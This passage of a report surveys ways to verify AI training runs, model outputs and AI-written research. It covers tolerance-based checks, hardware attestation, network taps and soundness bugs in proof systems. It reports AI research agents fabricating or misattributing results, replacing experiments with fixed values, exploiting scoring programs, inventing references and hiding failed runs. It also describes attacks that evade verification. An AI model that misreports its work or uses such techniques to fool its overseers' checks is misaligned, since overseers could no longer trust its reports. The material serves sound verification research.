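On Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, the method slowed the provider by 0.3%. Across the four models tested, searching for the disputed operation took the challenger 0.39 to 1.24 times as much computing as running the model once. The range is wide because some operations take far more computing than others. Yao and colleagues also designed attacks that nudged the model towards a chosen output while staying inside the limits. With the worst-case limits, up to 2.4% of attacks on Qwen3-8B succeeded. None succeeded with the measured limits, and none of the honest runs failed. The measured limits are tighter, but they need a committee with an honest majority, which is a stronger assumption than the single honest provider that refereed delegation needs.

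*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to training, where small differences build up over many steps. The provider saves its state every 2,000 steps and commits to all the saved states when it finishes. A random draw then selects some intervals, and a committee reruns them. The committee computes the gradients at its own final weights and at the provider's, then compares the two sets entry by entry. It compares gradients rather than weights because some training settings make cheating less visible in the weights.

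The limits come from honest runs on ten types of GPU, nine from Nvidia and one from AMD. They cover differences from the smallest to the largest, because a single overall distance could hide a large change in a few entries. For Qwen3-4B, saving the state every 2,000 steps instead of every step cut storage by a factor of 1,996, and the system needed 14.3% more computation than unchecked training. When Su and colleagues applied limits measured on one dataset to another, they rejected up to 1.1% of honest intervals.

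None of the attacks the researchers tried got past OVIG, whether the provider skipped data, reused old gradients or deliberately steered the model within the limits. The steering attack defeated proof-of-learning and Choi and colleagues' method in at least one setting each. But the researchers chose these attacks themselves, and none targeted the optimizer's running averages, which Liu and Sharma's software compares in full.

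#### Deposits

Both systems rely partly on a deposit, and the provider loses some or all of it if a check fails. In the model that Yao and colleagues use, the penalty has to exceed the savings from cheating divided by the probability of detection. If a cheaper model would save a provider $100 and checks catch 5% of such cases, the penalty must be more than $2,000.

This works when the provider wants to save money on computing. A company whose market value depends on a benchmark score could gain far more from a false result than it saved on GPUs, and few companies would put up a deposit large enough to cover that gain. Su and colleagues include such outside gains in their formula, but the client would have to estimate them.

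### Signed attestation

Attestation avoids both replay and disputes by having the hardware sign a statement about what it ran. The program runs in a trusted execution environment, an area of the machine that other software can't read or change. The manufacturer puts a secret signing key inside each chip and publishes a way to recognise its signatures. When the machine starts, the chip hashes the software it loads, then signs this hash along with data from the program, such as hashes of the model's weights and the output. The verifier checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip and that the software hash matches a program whose code it has examined.

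For the benchmark in earlier examples, a signed statement could record that a known program ran weights with a given hash on the 500 questions and counted 355 correct answers. The developer could use its ordinary floating-point software, keep the weights secret and include the grading program without writing a circuit. Srivastava et al. and Yao et al. both note that running inside a trusted environment slows the work.

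The verifier now has to trust the manufacturer's design, firmware and handling of the keys. Yao and colleagues object to depending on a single vendor and mention side channels, through which an attacker works out secrets from traces such as timing. Srivastava and colleagues warn that clients lose all security guarantees if an attacker extracts the key from even one GPU. With that key, the attacker can sign a statement about a computation that never took place, and the verifier can't detect the forgery until the manufacturer learns of the theft and cancels the key.

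Physical access makes such attacks easier, and here the untrusted party usually owns the machine. The owner can probe the wires between the processor and its memory, disturb the power supply at a chosen moment so that the chip skips a security check, or take the chip apart to look for the key. Encrypting the memory hides its contents from a probe, but the owner may still be able to record an old encrypted value and put it back later. These attacks take skill and equipment, but one success may be enough to forge any number of statements. An auditor can make them harder with seals, cameras and inspections, but the verifier then has to trust the inspectors.

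### Network taps

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose monitoring frontier training runs with network taps, which are devices on the cables between machines that copy or hash the traffic. The GPUs exchange data at every step, so this record fixes some of the run's intermediate results while the run is happening. A verifier can later replay a random sample of the declared computation and compare the results with the record.

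Auditors can build and install the tap themselves, so they don't have to rely on the GPU manufacturer's keys. On its own, a tap shows only that certain data crossed a cable, and it records nothing about work that stays inside one machine. Someone with physical access could run another cable around the tap or tamper with the device, so the guarantee depends on auditors knowing about every connection and checking regularly that nobody has changed them.

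### The methods compared

| Method | Added cost | What the verifier must trust | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization tests with some replay, Choi and colleagues | From 1.3% of training compute | That nobody finds an attack the tests miss | None proven; the tests caught the published forgeries |
| Signed log with random replay, Liu and Sharma | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory | That the trainer can't extract or alter the obfuscated program | k false steps escape with probability (1 − p)^k if every replay of a false step exposes it |
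| Refereed delegation with fixed-order arithmetic, Arun and colleagues | At least twice the work, plus 67% or more for training with fixed-order arithmetic | That at least one provider is honest | The exact result |
| Audit with recorded rounding, Srivastava and colleagues | 1.2 to 1.4 times the training time, and a full rerun for each audit | That at least one auditor is honest | The exact result, apart from the trainer's choices in close rounding cases |
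| Output checks with tolerances, Yao and colleagues | 0.3% more time, and 0.39 to 1.24 model runs per dispute | That someone challenges false results and most committee members are honest | The disputed operation lies within measured limits |
| Sampled training checks with tolerances, Su and colleagues | 14.3% more computing | That most committee members and whoever sets the limits are honest, and that deposits deter cheating | The sampled intervals lie within measured limits |
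| Hardware attestation | Some slowdown | The manufacturer, and that nobody has extracted a key | A known program ran on a genuine chip |
| Network tap with replay | The device, inspections and replays | That the tap covers every connection and nobody has tampered with it | The sampled traffic matches the declared computation |
| Cryptographic proof | About 40 to 95 times the computing for a model's replies; out of reach for training large models | The cryptographic assumptions and the verifier's own code | The exact relation holds, except with a tiny, stated probability of error |

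## Testing the proof system itself

A proof system with a bug can accept a false claim, even if the mathematics behind it is correct. A developer whose model correctly answers 200 of 500 benchmark questions could then publish a proof that it correctly answered 355, and every reader's computer would accept the proof.

Chaliasos, Ernstberger and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, collected 141 security bugs in SNARK software, reported between 2018 and 2024. Most came from the reports of professional auditors. The survey sorts them by the part of the system where the mistake lay:

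| Part of the system | Bugs | Bugs that break soundness |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit | 99 | 94 |
| Compiler that turns source code into a circuit | 6 | 2 |
| Setup, prover and verifier | 23 | 17 |
| Application code around the proof | 13 | 11 |

Of the 17 bugs that don't break soundness, 14 affect completeness, mostly by stopping an honest prover from proving something true, and three leak private data. The counts partly reflect where auditors look. Audit reports supplied 86 of the circuit bugs and none of the compiler bugs, which all came from the projects' own bug trackers. Many reports didn't include a working attack, so some of the bugs may be unexploitable.

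### A missing constraint

Of the 99 circuit bugs, 95 result from too few constraints. The prover's software may compute a value correctly, but unless an equation ties that value to the others, a dishonest prover can replace it with anything. Ordinary tests miss these bugs because they run an honest prover. zkSecurity, a firm that audits proof systems, describes a case from 2019 in which one line of a circuit library set a value with "=" instead of "<==", the symbol that also adds a constraint. An attacker could have used the mistake to drain Tornado Cash, a service for private cryptocurrency payments.

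In *Circuit Breaker*, Tkachov describes a similar gap in RISC Zero's zkVM, which Christoph Hochrainer found in May 2025. Many of a processor's instructions read two registers (small storage slots) and write the result to a third. In versions 2.0.0 to 2.0.2, the circuit lacked a constraint that kept the two input registers apart, so a dishonest prover could pass off one as the other. For example, when dividing 7 by 5, the prover could replace the 5 with the 7 and obtain an accepted proof that the remainder is 0 instead of 2. Tkachov writes that any other value was possible too, although the mix-up he describes leads most directly to 0.

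A missing constraint in RISC Zero's proof system affected every instruction with two input registers and one output register, and application developers had no way to protect themselves. RISC Zero added the constraint and used an emergency stop to disable the affected verifiers on blockchains.

### Between the source code and the circuit

A compiler can introduce the same kind of gap when it removes a constraint that looks redundant. In a zkVM the circuit stays fixed, but the program still goes through a compiler and includes library code. Miggo's *Arbitrary code execution in guest via memory safety failure in sys_read* describes a bug in the library code that RISC Zero programs use to request their input. The input comes from the host, the computer that runs the prover, which the verifier doesn't trust. A crafted reply from the host could overwrite the program's memory and make it run different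 code. If a grading program read a model's answers this way, the host could have changed its pass mark. The circuit worked correctly, because it recorded exactly what the altered program did. RISC Zero replaced the faulty code with a version that checks where it writes.

### Claims left out of the hash

In a published proof, the challenges come from a hash of everything the prover has fixed so far. Suppose the verifier's last check is 3a + 5b = 46, where the 3 and the 5 come from the hash and the prover supplies a and b. An honest prover would supply a = 2 and b = 8. If a and b went into the hash, changing either one also changes the 3 and the 5, so the check fails. If a and b were left out of the hash, the prover can choose a = 7, solve for b = 5 and still get 46.

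OtterSec's *Unfaithful Claims* (2026) reports this mistake in six proof systems:

| System | What the hash left out | What a prover could falsify | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jolt | Claimed sums in the sum-checks | The program's execution | 3 October 2025 |
| Nexus | Each component's total in the lookup check | The program's execution | 24 October 2025 |
| Cairo-M | The program's public data | Its output and final state | 31 October 2025 |
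| Binius64 | Public inputs and outputs | The inputs and outputs themselves | 29 December 2025 |
| Expander | Public inputs | The output, along with an altered input | 21 January 2026 |
| Ceno | Combined records of memory reads, writes and lookups | The consistency of those records | 5 March 2026 |

OtterSec, a security company, turned two of the bugs into public exercises in which the solver has to prove a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem, although none exists. The fix in each system was one or two lines that hash the missing value before deriving the challenges. Four of the teams made the fix within a week of the report, while Ceno's team took about four months.

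OtterSec's explanation of why six separate teams made the same mistake starts with academic papers. These usually describe a live protocol, where the prover has to send each value before it sees the next challenge, and leave programmers to work out what goes into the hash. Chaliasos and colleagues trace an earlier bug of this type, Frozen Heart, to an incomplete description in the original Plonk paper. Modern systems also consist of modules, and the developer of each may assume that another module hashes the value. Hashing takes time too, so developers under pressure to speed up their provers look for values they can leave out of the hash.

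Some systems reduce the risk by automatically hashing everything in the proof as the verifier reads it. Binius64 was designed to do this, but its public inputs reached the verifier separately from the proof, and the developers overlooked the need to hash them.

### Checks that the verifier skipped

Jolt had another soundness bug in 2026. Kim (2026), in *Breaking Jolt’s Verifier with an Unbound Uni-Skip Claim*, traces it to an optimisation that replaces several rounds of a sum-check with one larger polynomial. In an ordinary round, the verifier uses the prover's polynomial to compute the next value to be proved. After the optimised round, Jolt's verifier accepted that value from the prover without checking it against the polynomial. A cheating prover could therefore join two parts of a proof that each looked correct but referred to different statements.

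Kim demonstrated the bug on a program that returns its input unchanged. The input was 1333337, and the verifier accepted a proof that the output was 1333338. Jolt's developers fixed the bug by adding the comparison, and the corrected verifier rejects the forged proof.

The SP1 bug CVE-2026-40323 was also caused by a missing comparison. SP1 proves a long run in segments, called shards, and merges their proofs recursively. According to OSV's *SP1 V6 Recursion Circuit Row-Count Binding Gap* (2026), a public security notice, the recursion circuit took the sizes of each shard's tables from one list to check the commitment and from another to evaluate the committed polynomials. It never checked that the two lists agreed.

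A dishonest prover could therefore build a merged proof from a shard proof that SP1's ordinary verifier would reject. Some of the tables describe the circuit itself, so the prover might also have misrepresented what it was proving. Nobody has shown how to forge an arbitrary statement this way, because changing one table's layout also restricts the related tables. But the notice warns against relying on this obstacle, which wasn't designed as a protection. The bug affected versions 6.0.0 to 6.0.2, and version 6.1.0 fixes it by comparing the two lists. The ordinary verifier was safe because it derives both sets of sizes from the same data.

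SP1's recursion had failed before. In version 3, the circuit did not fully constrain a flag that marked a merged proof as complete. *Responsible disclosure of an exploit in Succinct's SP1 zkVM*, by the software company LambdaClass, explains that this bug and a second one together allowed false proofs. LambdaClass and two partners found the problem, and Succinct found the flag bug independently. The vulnerability database GCVE records that the faulty code had been part of an audit. Blockworks' *Succinct’s SP1 bug sparks transparency debate in ZK security* reports that Succinct fixed the problem before any funds were at risk and told customers through GitHub and Telegram, but that critics wanted more openness.

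### An unfinished setup

The 2024 survey found only one setup error among its 141 bugs, and no publicly known case of criminals exploiting a SNARK. The first known thefts exploited setup errors. In February 2026 an attacker took about $5,000 from Veil, a private payment service that relied on Groth16. This proof system needs a setup in two phases, the second specific to each circuit, and zkSecurity reports that Veil had skipped the second. As a result, two secret-dependent numbers in the verifier were equal, and anyone who noticed could forge proofs. zkSecurity also reports that well-meaning hackers removed about $1.5 million from another system with the same mistake before a thief could.

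Earlier thefts may have gone undetected. Zcash, a private cryptocurrency, had a bug that allowed counterfeiting, and zkSecurity notes that nobody knows whether anyone used it. A zero-knowledge proof hides the prover's data, so it can also hide the evidence of an attack.

### A circuit that computes its own challenges

All of these bugs can be fixed, but Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov (2025) found a problem that remains even when the code follows the specification exactly. They studied the 2008 protocol of Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, known as GKR, in the single-message form that companies use. They showed how to build, for any hash function, a circuit for which the verifier accepts a false statement.

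Cryptography Engineering's *How to prove false statements? (Part 3)* explains the idea with an invented proof system that has one weak challenge among 2²⁵⁶. A prover who receives this challenge can answer it even if the claim is false. Suppose the weak challenge is the circuit's true output. If a prover computes the challenge and then rewrites the circuit to output it, the challenge changes, because it comes from a hash that covers the circuit.

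The prover can get around this by putting a copy of the hash function inside the circuit. The circuit hashes the same data that the verifier will hash and outputs the resulting challenge. The prover doesn't need to know the challenge when it writes the circuit, so nothing has to change afterwards. The prover can then claim a different output, and the verifier will accept the proof. GKR is more complicated than the invented system, but the same trick can exploit a weakness in it.

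The trick also works inside a useful program. Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Figure Out How To Prove Lies* (2025) gives the example of a program that marks homework. An altered version gives every student the same mark as the original would, but it lets a student with wrong answers prove that the program marked those answers correct.

Researchers disagree about whether this threatens real systems. Since the early 2000s, cryptographers have known of protocols that fail with every hash function, but they had designed those to fail. People use GKR, and *The Last Challenge Attack*, a 2026 conference paper, calls it non-contrived, but the circuit is very contrived. Thaler told Quanta Magazine that real applications are unlikely to use such programs, because others would probably be more efficient, and that in the near term he worried more about ordinary bugs in how programmers apply Fiat-Shamir.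 Two months after the article appeared, OtterSec reported such a bug in Jolt, which comes from the investment firm where Thaler works.

Ran Canetti, a cryptographer at Boston University, sees more danger. Programmers often modify code to run on different systems, and an attacker could hide the malicious part in a program too complex to audit thoroughly. Eylon Yogev of Bar-Ilan University believes attackers could use the method to steal money.

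Much of the disagreement depends on who writes the program. Thaler's argument is convincing when a neutral party has chosen a short program that many people have read, but weaker when the prover supplies the program, as when a developer writes the grading code for its own benchmark score.

Khovratovich and colleagues proposed a defence, and Polyhedra quickly added it to Expander, which uses GKR. Yogev and Gal Arnon later proposed another. Both defences require the program to be less complex than the hash function, so that it can't contain a copy of that function. Recursion makes this difficult, because a circuit that checks a proof has to recompute the hashes.

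*How to prove more false statements* (Fenzi, 2026) extends the attack to systems where a program generates the equations to be proved, including variants of the well-known proof systems Spartan and Aurora. The attack works only if the attacker controls the program and the conversion into equations is flexible enough. Fenzi also proves that a system can prevent this attack by deriving its first challenge from a hash of the generated equations instead of a hash of the program.

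A live verifier avoids the problem by picking its challenges at random after the prover has committed to the circuit and the data, so the circuit can't compute them while it runs. In the invented system, the chance of hitting the weak challenge is then 1 in 2²⁵⁶. A live exchange also prevents the mistake in the six systems, provided the prover sends each value before the verifier replies. It doesn't help with a missing constraint or a skipped comparison. An auditor who can question a developer directly should therefore do so, although other readers then have to trust the auditor.

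### A correct proof of the wrong program

In RISC-V, register 0 always holds zero. SP1 stored its registers at the lowest addresses of ordinary memory, so a program that wrote to address 0 could change register 0. LambdaClass' *The future of ZK is in RISC-V zkVMs* describes a program that wrote a value to an address, both chosen by the prover, and then ran a correct test for prime numbers. With the right inputs, the program reported that 42 was prime, and SP1 produced a proof that the verifier accepted.

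Succinct replied that it already assumes programs are well-formed and not malicious, and that "the resulting proof is meaningless if the program is corrupt". It asked Zellic, an auditing company, whether any harmless-looking programs were affected. Zellic answered in *The question at hand* that none were, because a program that writes to such an address is already invalid. It concluded that the design was not a vulnerability in itself, but recommended documenting it and adding checks. According to its *SP1 Security Update*, Succinct did both, and also added constraints that stop programs from reading or writing register memory directly.

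LambdaClass objected that software always has bugs and that a dangerous line is hard to spot when a program relies on many outside libraries. This is the stronger point for anyone who relies on a proof. Sigma Prime's *SP1 zkVM Security Guide* advises developers to treat the prover as potentially malicious and able to feed the program any input. A memory error that would only crash an ordinary program may then let the prover control the result. Succinct is right that a proof can't make a bad program good, but reviewers expect register 0 to be zero, and SP1 made their review less reliable by departing from that rule.

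A reader should ask who reviewed the program and its libraries, and whether the reviewed source code compiles to exactly the program identified in the proof.

### Finding the bugs first

Chaliasos and colleagues examined 75 audit reports that identified SNARK bugs and found only five in which the auditors had used specialised SNARK tools. More recent projects rely on automated testing. zkSecurity's *Introducing zkvmBlast* describes a fuzzer, a program that generates large numbers of test cases. The fuzzer runs the same program on several zkVMs and on a trusted simulator of a RISC-V processor, and any disagreement points to a possible bug. To look for soundness bugs, it imitates a dishonest prover by changing one value during proving, such as the result of an addition, and checks whether an unmodified verifier still accepts the proof.

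By the time of the 2026 announcement, the fuzzer had found seven new bugs in SP1, Pico and OpenVM. Three stopped an honest prover from proving a valid program. For example, RISC-V discards any result written to register 0, but SP1 and Pico could not prove a program that added 7 and 3 and wrote the answer there. In the other four, the zkVM ran an invalid program when it should have stopped. None of the seven made a verifier accept a false proof, but in one case the prover reported success before the verifier rejected the result.

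The fuzzer detected only one soundness bug, a known one in RISC Zero's memory checks that zkSecurity reproduced to test the fuzzer. Finding no new soundness bugs is weak evidence that the other systems are sound. The dishonest-prover tests cover only three zkVMs so far, and each test changes a single value. A forgery like those in the six systems changes several values so that they fit together, which random changes almost never do.

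A formal proof covers every possible input, while a fuzzer tries only some. Succinct and Nethermind, an engineering company, formally verified that SP1's constraints for individual RISC-V instructions are sound. They did not verify completeness, and SP1 turned out to be unable to prove some valid jumps. Their proofs also did not cover the recursion circuit, which contained CVE-2026-40323. Chaliasos and colleagues suggest formally verifying the verifier, which is more manageable because its scope is limited. This still requires a correct specification of what the verifier should check, including everything that must go into the hash.

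Another safeguard is a second verifier, written from the specification by a different team. Running it takes little extra computing, and it would probably have caught the skipped comparison in Jolt. It wouldn't catch a missing constraint or a faulty setup, because both verifiers would use the same circuit and the same setup. A second proof system would catch those errors, and some blockchain operators are experimenting with accepting a result only if two systems agree. This roughly doubles the proving work if both are SNARKs, and a disagreement halts the system until someone resolves it. The six systems with the same hashing mistake show that separate teams don't always make independent errors.

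Bug bounties pay outsiders to look for flaws. Code4rena's *SP1 Bug Bounty*, which prioritizes soundness bugs, led to the discovery of CVE-2026-40323. Some companies have offered up to $500,000 for one bug, but attackers could earn more by exploiting it, since the blockchain systems in the 2024 survey held over $1 billion.

In July 2026 zkSecurity reported that its AI auditor had found a soundness bug in OpenVM that let a prover forge a cryptographic check. The company also tested a set of instructions for AI coding agents on known bugs in circuits written in the language Circom. The agents found up to 66 of 70 bugs when pointed at the faulty circuits, and up to 40 of 56 when they had to search the whole codebase. These are the company's own figures, and the models may have seen some of the published bugs in training.

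### What the reader still trusts

A proof replaces trust in the developer with trust in a program, a compiler, a circuit, a setup, a verifier and a hash function. All of these can be public and stay the same from one claim to the next, so outsiders can examine them in a way they can't examine the developer's honesty, and any fix helps everyone.

Exploiting the soundness bugs described here also takes a prover who sets out to cheat. If a memory fault corrupts one of an honest developer's results, the proof will almost certainly fail, even if the system is missing a constraint somewhere else. A flawed proof system therefore still protects readers well against accidents, but it protects them against a skilled and determined cheat only until the cheat finds the flaw.

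The main disadvantage is that many claims depend on the same code. A dishonest evaluator spoils only its own results, while one missing constraint in RISC Zero put every application built on any of three versions at risk. A reader should note which version of the software produced a proof and look for later security notices. If the bug was in the verifier, running the corrected verifier on the old proof is often enough. If it was in the circuit, the developer has to prove the result again, which is possible only if it kept the weights and the answers.

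## Which outputs of AI research can be checked this way

An AI research agent is a language model that searches the literature, runs code and writes up results, often working for days without help. The paper it writes may contain a theorem, a program, a benchmark score, a statistical test, an ablation (a repeat of an experiment with one part of the method removed) and an explanation of why the method works. Even a flawless proof system can verify only claims that someone can state exactly.

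| Output | Exact statement | Cheapest adequate check | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formally stated theorem | This file proves statement S | Run a proof checker on the file | That S means what the paper's prose suggests |
| Program with an exact test | Program P passes test suite T | Run the tests | How P behaves on inputs that T leaves out |
| Evaluation score | Weights with hash H get 355 of 500 questions right under a fixed grading program | Rerun the benchmark if the weights are public; otherwise a succinct proof or hardware attestation | That the questions were new to the model, and how many models the developer tried |
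| Training run | Program T, data D and seed s give weights with hash H | Rerun a small run; replay random steps of a large one | Where the data came from, and what other runs took place |
| Statistical analysis | Script A on data D gives an effect of 0.12 with p = 0.03 | Rerun the script; a succinct proof if the data are private | That the test suits the data, and how many other tests the author tried |
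| Ablation | Two configurations differ only in the listed lines and average 71% and 66% over five seeds | Compare the files and rerun some seeds | That the author tuned both versions equally well, and why the score fell |
| Claim of novelty | Only a substitute, such as "this search of this database found no match" | A search by someone who knows the field | That nobody has published the result elsewhere or in other words |
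| Explanation of results | None beyond the numbers it cites | Expert reading, and a new experiment that could contradict it | The explanation itself |

### Where rerunning the work is enough

If a reader has the code and the data, and the program takes a second, a succinct proof saves no work and keeps nothing secret. At the zkVM overhead that Setty and Thaler estimated, proving a one-second statistical script could take more than a day on the same machine. A reader who reruns the script can also change something, such as the random seed, and see whether the result holds.

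Some answers are easy to check even when they were hard to find. An agent might spend a month finding the factors of a large number, but a reader can check them by multiplying. A succinct proof is useful mainly when the work would take too long to repeat, or when it depends on something the author won't release, such as model weights or patient records.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, most of them written by an unreleased model. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the manuscripts form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems. OpenAI also released Lean proofs of many results. Lean is a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre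 errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have one.

A succinct proof would add almost nothing to these results, because anyone can download the Lean file and check it. It would help only an author who wanted to show that a proof existed without publishing it.

The other results depend on human readers. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, citing the website Retraction Watch, reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two. OpenAI also reworked 14 others. It said its own audit had found the problems, but Infobae, citing Scientific American, credits outside experts. Lean would have rejected an argument with such an error, because the next step would not follow. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that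 he expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

Readers of a Lean proof still have to judge its statement and assumptions, as Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* points out. A file can include an assumption without proving it, so readers should have Lean list them. The statement can also differ from what the headline suggests. In September OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, explain that the proof concerns a fluid driven by an outside force, while most people mean the version without one. Even if Lean accepted every line, a reader could still believe that OpenAI had solved the version without the force. The human review, which included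 confirming that the Lean statement matches the mathematical claim, was incomplete when they wrote.

Lean can't establish that a result is new either. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the model had found solutions other people had already published. The website listed the problems as open only because its owner didn't know of a solution. Lean would have accepted valid formal proofs of all ten without exposing the mistake.

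A correct proof also doesn't have to explain anything. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague tried to read the manuscript on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible.

Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. That list would help readers judge how capable the model is, but it wouldn't affect whether a proof is correct. By contrast, unreported failures do matter when a benchmark score is the best of many attempts.

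### Errors in AI-written papers

Most AI research consists of experiments, and there is no equivalent of Lean for checking them. *FABSCORE*, by Chen, Zhao and colleagues, measured how often the numbers in AI-written papers match the code behind them. Their tool, FabScore, has an AI coding agent list every reported result, read the code and run it where necessary. In 144 papers with 6,978 claims, the agent confirmed 50.0%, could not decide 28.8%, and found that 21.2% conflicted with the code, the data or the results. The paper calls these conflicts fabrications, even when nothing suggests an intent to deceive.

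The sample included 54 papers from a 2025 conference for research with AI as the main author. Of these, 70.4% contained at least one fabrication, as did 59.3% of the accepted papers. The conference's AI reviewers raised concerns about only 13.8% of the fabricated claims. The overall rate depends heavily on the mix of papers in the sample, because the rate per claim ranged from 0.4% for the newest system to 53.6% for one from 2025. Human experts confirmed 142 of the 144 fabrications that the tool found in 30 papers, but they didn't look for ones it had missed, so the true rate may be higher.

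A proof of execution covers only what the committed program did, so it would have directly exposed only a small part of what FabScore found. In 206 of the 1,479 fabricated claims, or 14%, the reported value conflicted with the program's actual results. Another 99 involved the wrong data, often synthetic data in place of a real dataset. The remaining 1,174 came from code that did something other than the experiment in the paper. For example, one paper's author could have proved that a script ran correctly even though it produced the reported success rate of 85.5% by adding random noise to a fixed value of 0.85.

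#### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) used a benchmark in which nine newer agents each wrote follow-ups to 15 recent scientific papers. An AI judge passed only 21 of the 135 submissions on research integrity. It found fixed values in place of results in only 1% of the relevant checks, but it found that the code differed from the paper's description in 52% of the checks on that point. For example, one paper claimed 400 passes through the training data when the logs showed 320, and another claimed ten random seeds when the agent had run nine.

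The researchers then traced 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand. Of the 53 results that lacked support, 47 were real values from the agent's own files that belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. Adjusted for how the researchers drew the sample, the share is 81%. One paper gave a fidelity of 0.9992 for its proposed method, but that number came from the baseline the method was supposed to beat. Another gave a "CNOT overhead multiplier" of 1.57, a measure of the resources a quantum computation needs, but the only matching value was a time of 1.57 seconds in a log. The other six numbers appeared nowhere relevant, though some were quoted from earlier papers or may have come from calculations that the agent never saved.

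Searching the files for each number would not find these mistakes, because the number does appear in them. In this study, such a search accepted 87–95% of the unsupported numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a checker that also compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels around it in the files. It then tries ten nearby values, such as 0.4573 and 0.4593 for a reported 0.4583, and certifies the number only if none of them fits as well as the reported one.

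Human annotators agreed with 78 of the checker's 85 certifications. But it certified only about a quarter of the results, and most of the rest were also correct, so a reader can't treat a missing certificate as evidence of an error. The annotators were also the researchers, and the sample comes from a single benchmark. More fundamentally, the checker assumes the result files are accurate, so an agent that wrote false ones could pass.

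#### Google's audit

*Science One Framework* (Meng and Pfister, 2026) describes an audit that Google ran on 75 papers by several AI research systems. The audit reran the code and compared the score, checked whether the code exploited the scoring program or read the answers, looked up every reference, and compared the method section with the code. In the worst system's papers, 21% of the references were to papers that don't exist. Several systems' papers described sophisticated algorithms when the code contained a simple fixed rule.

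Google's system, Science One, produced no invented references and came first on all four checks. It takes every reference from a literature database and links each claim to a file before it writes the paper. The same team designed both the system and the audit, so an outside test would be more convincing.

A proof of execution would deal with the errors in these studies as follows:

| Error | Frequency | Would a proof of execution expose it? |
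|---|---|---|
| The number conflicts with the program's results | 206 of 1,479 fabrications, Chen, Zhao and colleagues | Yes |
| The number has no source in the files | 6 of 53 unsupported numbers, Alfaqeeh and colleagues | Yes, if the author has to prove every number |
| The number comes from a different experiment | 47 of 53 unsupported numbers, Alfaqeeh and colleagues | Only if the statement names the experiment, metric and run |
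| Synthetic data replace the real dataset | 64.6% of the 99 data errors, Chen, Zhao and colleagues | Only if the statement includes a hash of the real dataset |
| Fixed or simulated values replace part of the experiment | 44.6% of the 1,174 experiment errors, Chen, Zhao and colleagues | No, because the program did output them |
| The code uses a wrong formula | 24.0% of the 1,174 experiment errors, Chen, Zhao and colleagues | No |
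| The code differs from the described method | 52% of the relevant checks, Alfaqeeh and colleagues | Only for exact details, such as the number of training passes |
| The code exploits the scoring program | No overall rate given | No |
| A reference doesn't exist | Up to 21% of a system's references, Meng and Pfister | No, but a database search finds it |

Selective reporting also passes this kind of check. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Owen in which agents ran many nearly identical training runs, submitted the best one for each dataset and barely mentioned the selection. Once Owen removed the improper selection, little of the claimed improvement remained.

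### Tying each number to its run

Several proposals call for recording an experiment while it runs, which takes far less computing than producing a cryptographic proof. Keita and Homan (2026) want conferences to require a signed record with every paper, in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*. A result is nonrepudiable if the record ties it to a particular run and the author can't later change or deny that record.

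The K-Veritas software monitors an experiment without altering it or reading the training data. It records the reported scores, the activity of the processor and graphics card, and hashes of the code, settings and printed output. A separate service signs the record with a key the author never holds. If the author later changes a score in the record from 71% to 74%, the signature no longer matches. Reviewers can compare the numbers in the paper with the signed record.

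The service also logs every run started under the software, including failed ones, so readers can see how many of those runs the author left out. It can't log runs made without the software. Keita and Homan admit that an author could write a script that does heavy computation and prints chosen numbers, though faking a large training run convincingly would take nearly as much work as doing it. An author who controls the operating system could also feed the software false readings. Their mathematical guarantee covers changes made to the record after the software creates it, and the record is only as reliable as the machine that produced it.

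A signed record shows what ran, but a reader may also need to know what was supposed to run. *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify* (Waks and Glocker, 2026) proposes a study contract that a person approves before the work starts. The contract fixes the question, data, methods, metrics and planned runs. If it lists 24 runs and 20 succeed, the report has to account for the other four. A reviewer who sees only the 20 results may find nothing wrong with them.

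Waks and Glocker explain why even a skilled reviewer can't solve this. Suppose a paper lacks a test that one contract requires and another makes optional. The paper is identical in both cases, so a reviewer who reads only the paper has to give the same verdict, which is wrong under one of the contracts.

The researchers tried the idea on eight pairs of study records, one sound and one with a planted fault. A simple program that had the contract caught all eight faults and raised no false alarms. Eighteen AI reviewers without the full contract flagged 104 of 144 faulty cases. Nearly all noticed contradictions, such as unequal budgets for the methods being compared, but only two noticed a missing description of how the data were split, and only one noticed a missing result file. The reviewers often declined to decide, and none declared a faulty record sound. The researchers invented the faults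 and gave their program the matching rule for each one, so its perfect score is weak evidence about real studies. The paper also hasn't been peer reviewed.

### Whether a high score shows a discovery

Suppose an agent runs 87 experiments and delivers a program with a high score. The score may be genuine, and the experiments may still have contributed nothing, because the same model could have written an equally good program from general knowledge. Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery*, propose the Discovery Certification Protocol to test for this:

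1. A secret test confirms that the result beats a baseline by a margin that the researchers chose in advance.
2. Fresh agents try to match the score by any valid method. They get the same model, budget and starting information, and the web pages that the first agent read, but none of its experimental results. A single success refutes the claim.
3. An optional test restarts the work from a saved point many times. Some agents receive true experimental results and others receive neutral messages, which shows how much the results helped.

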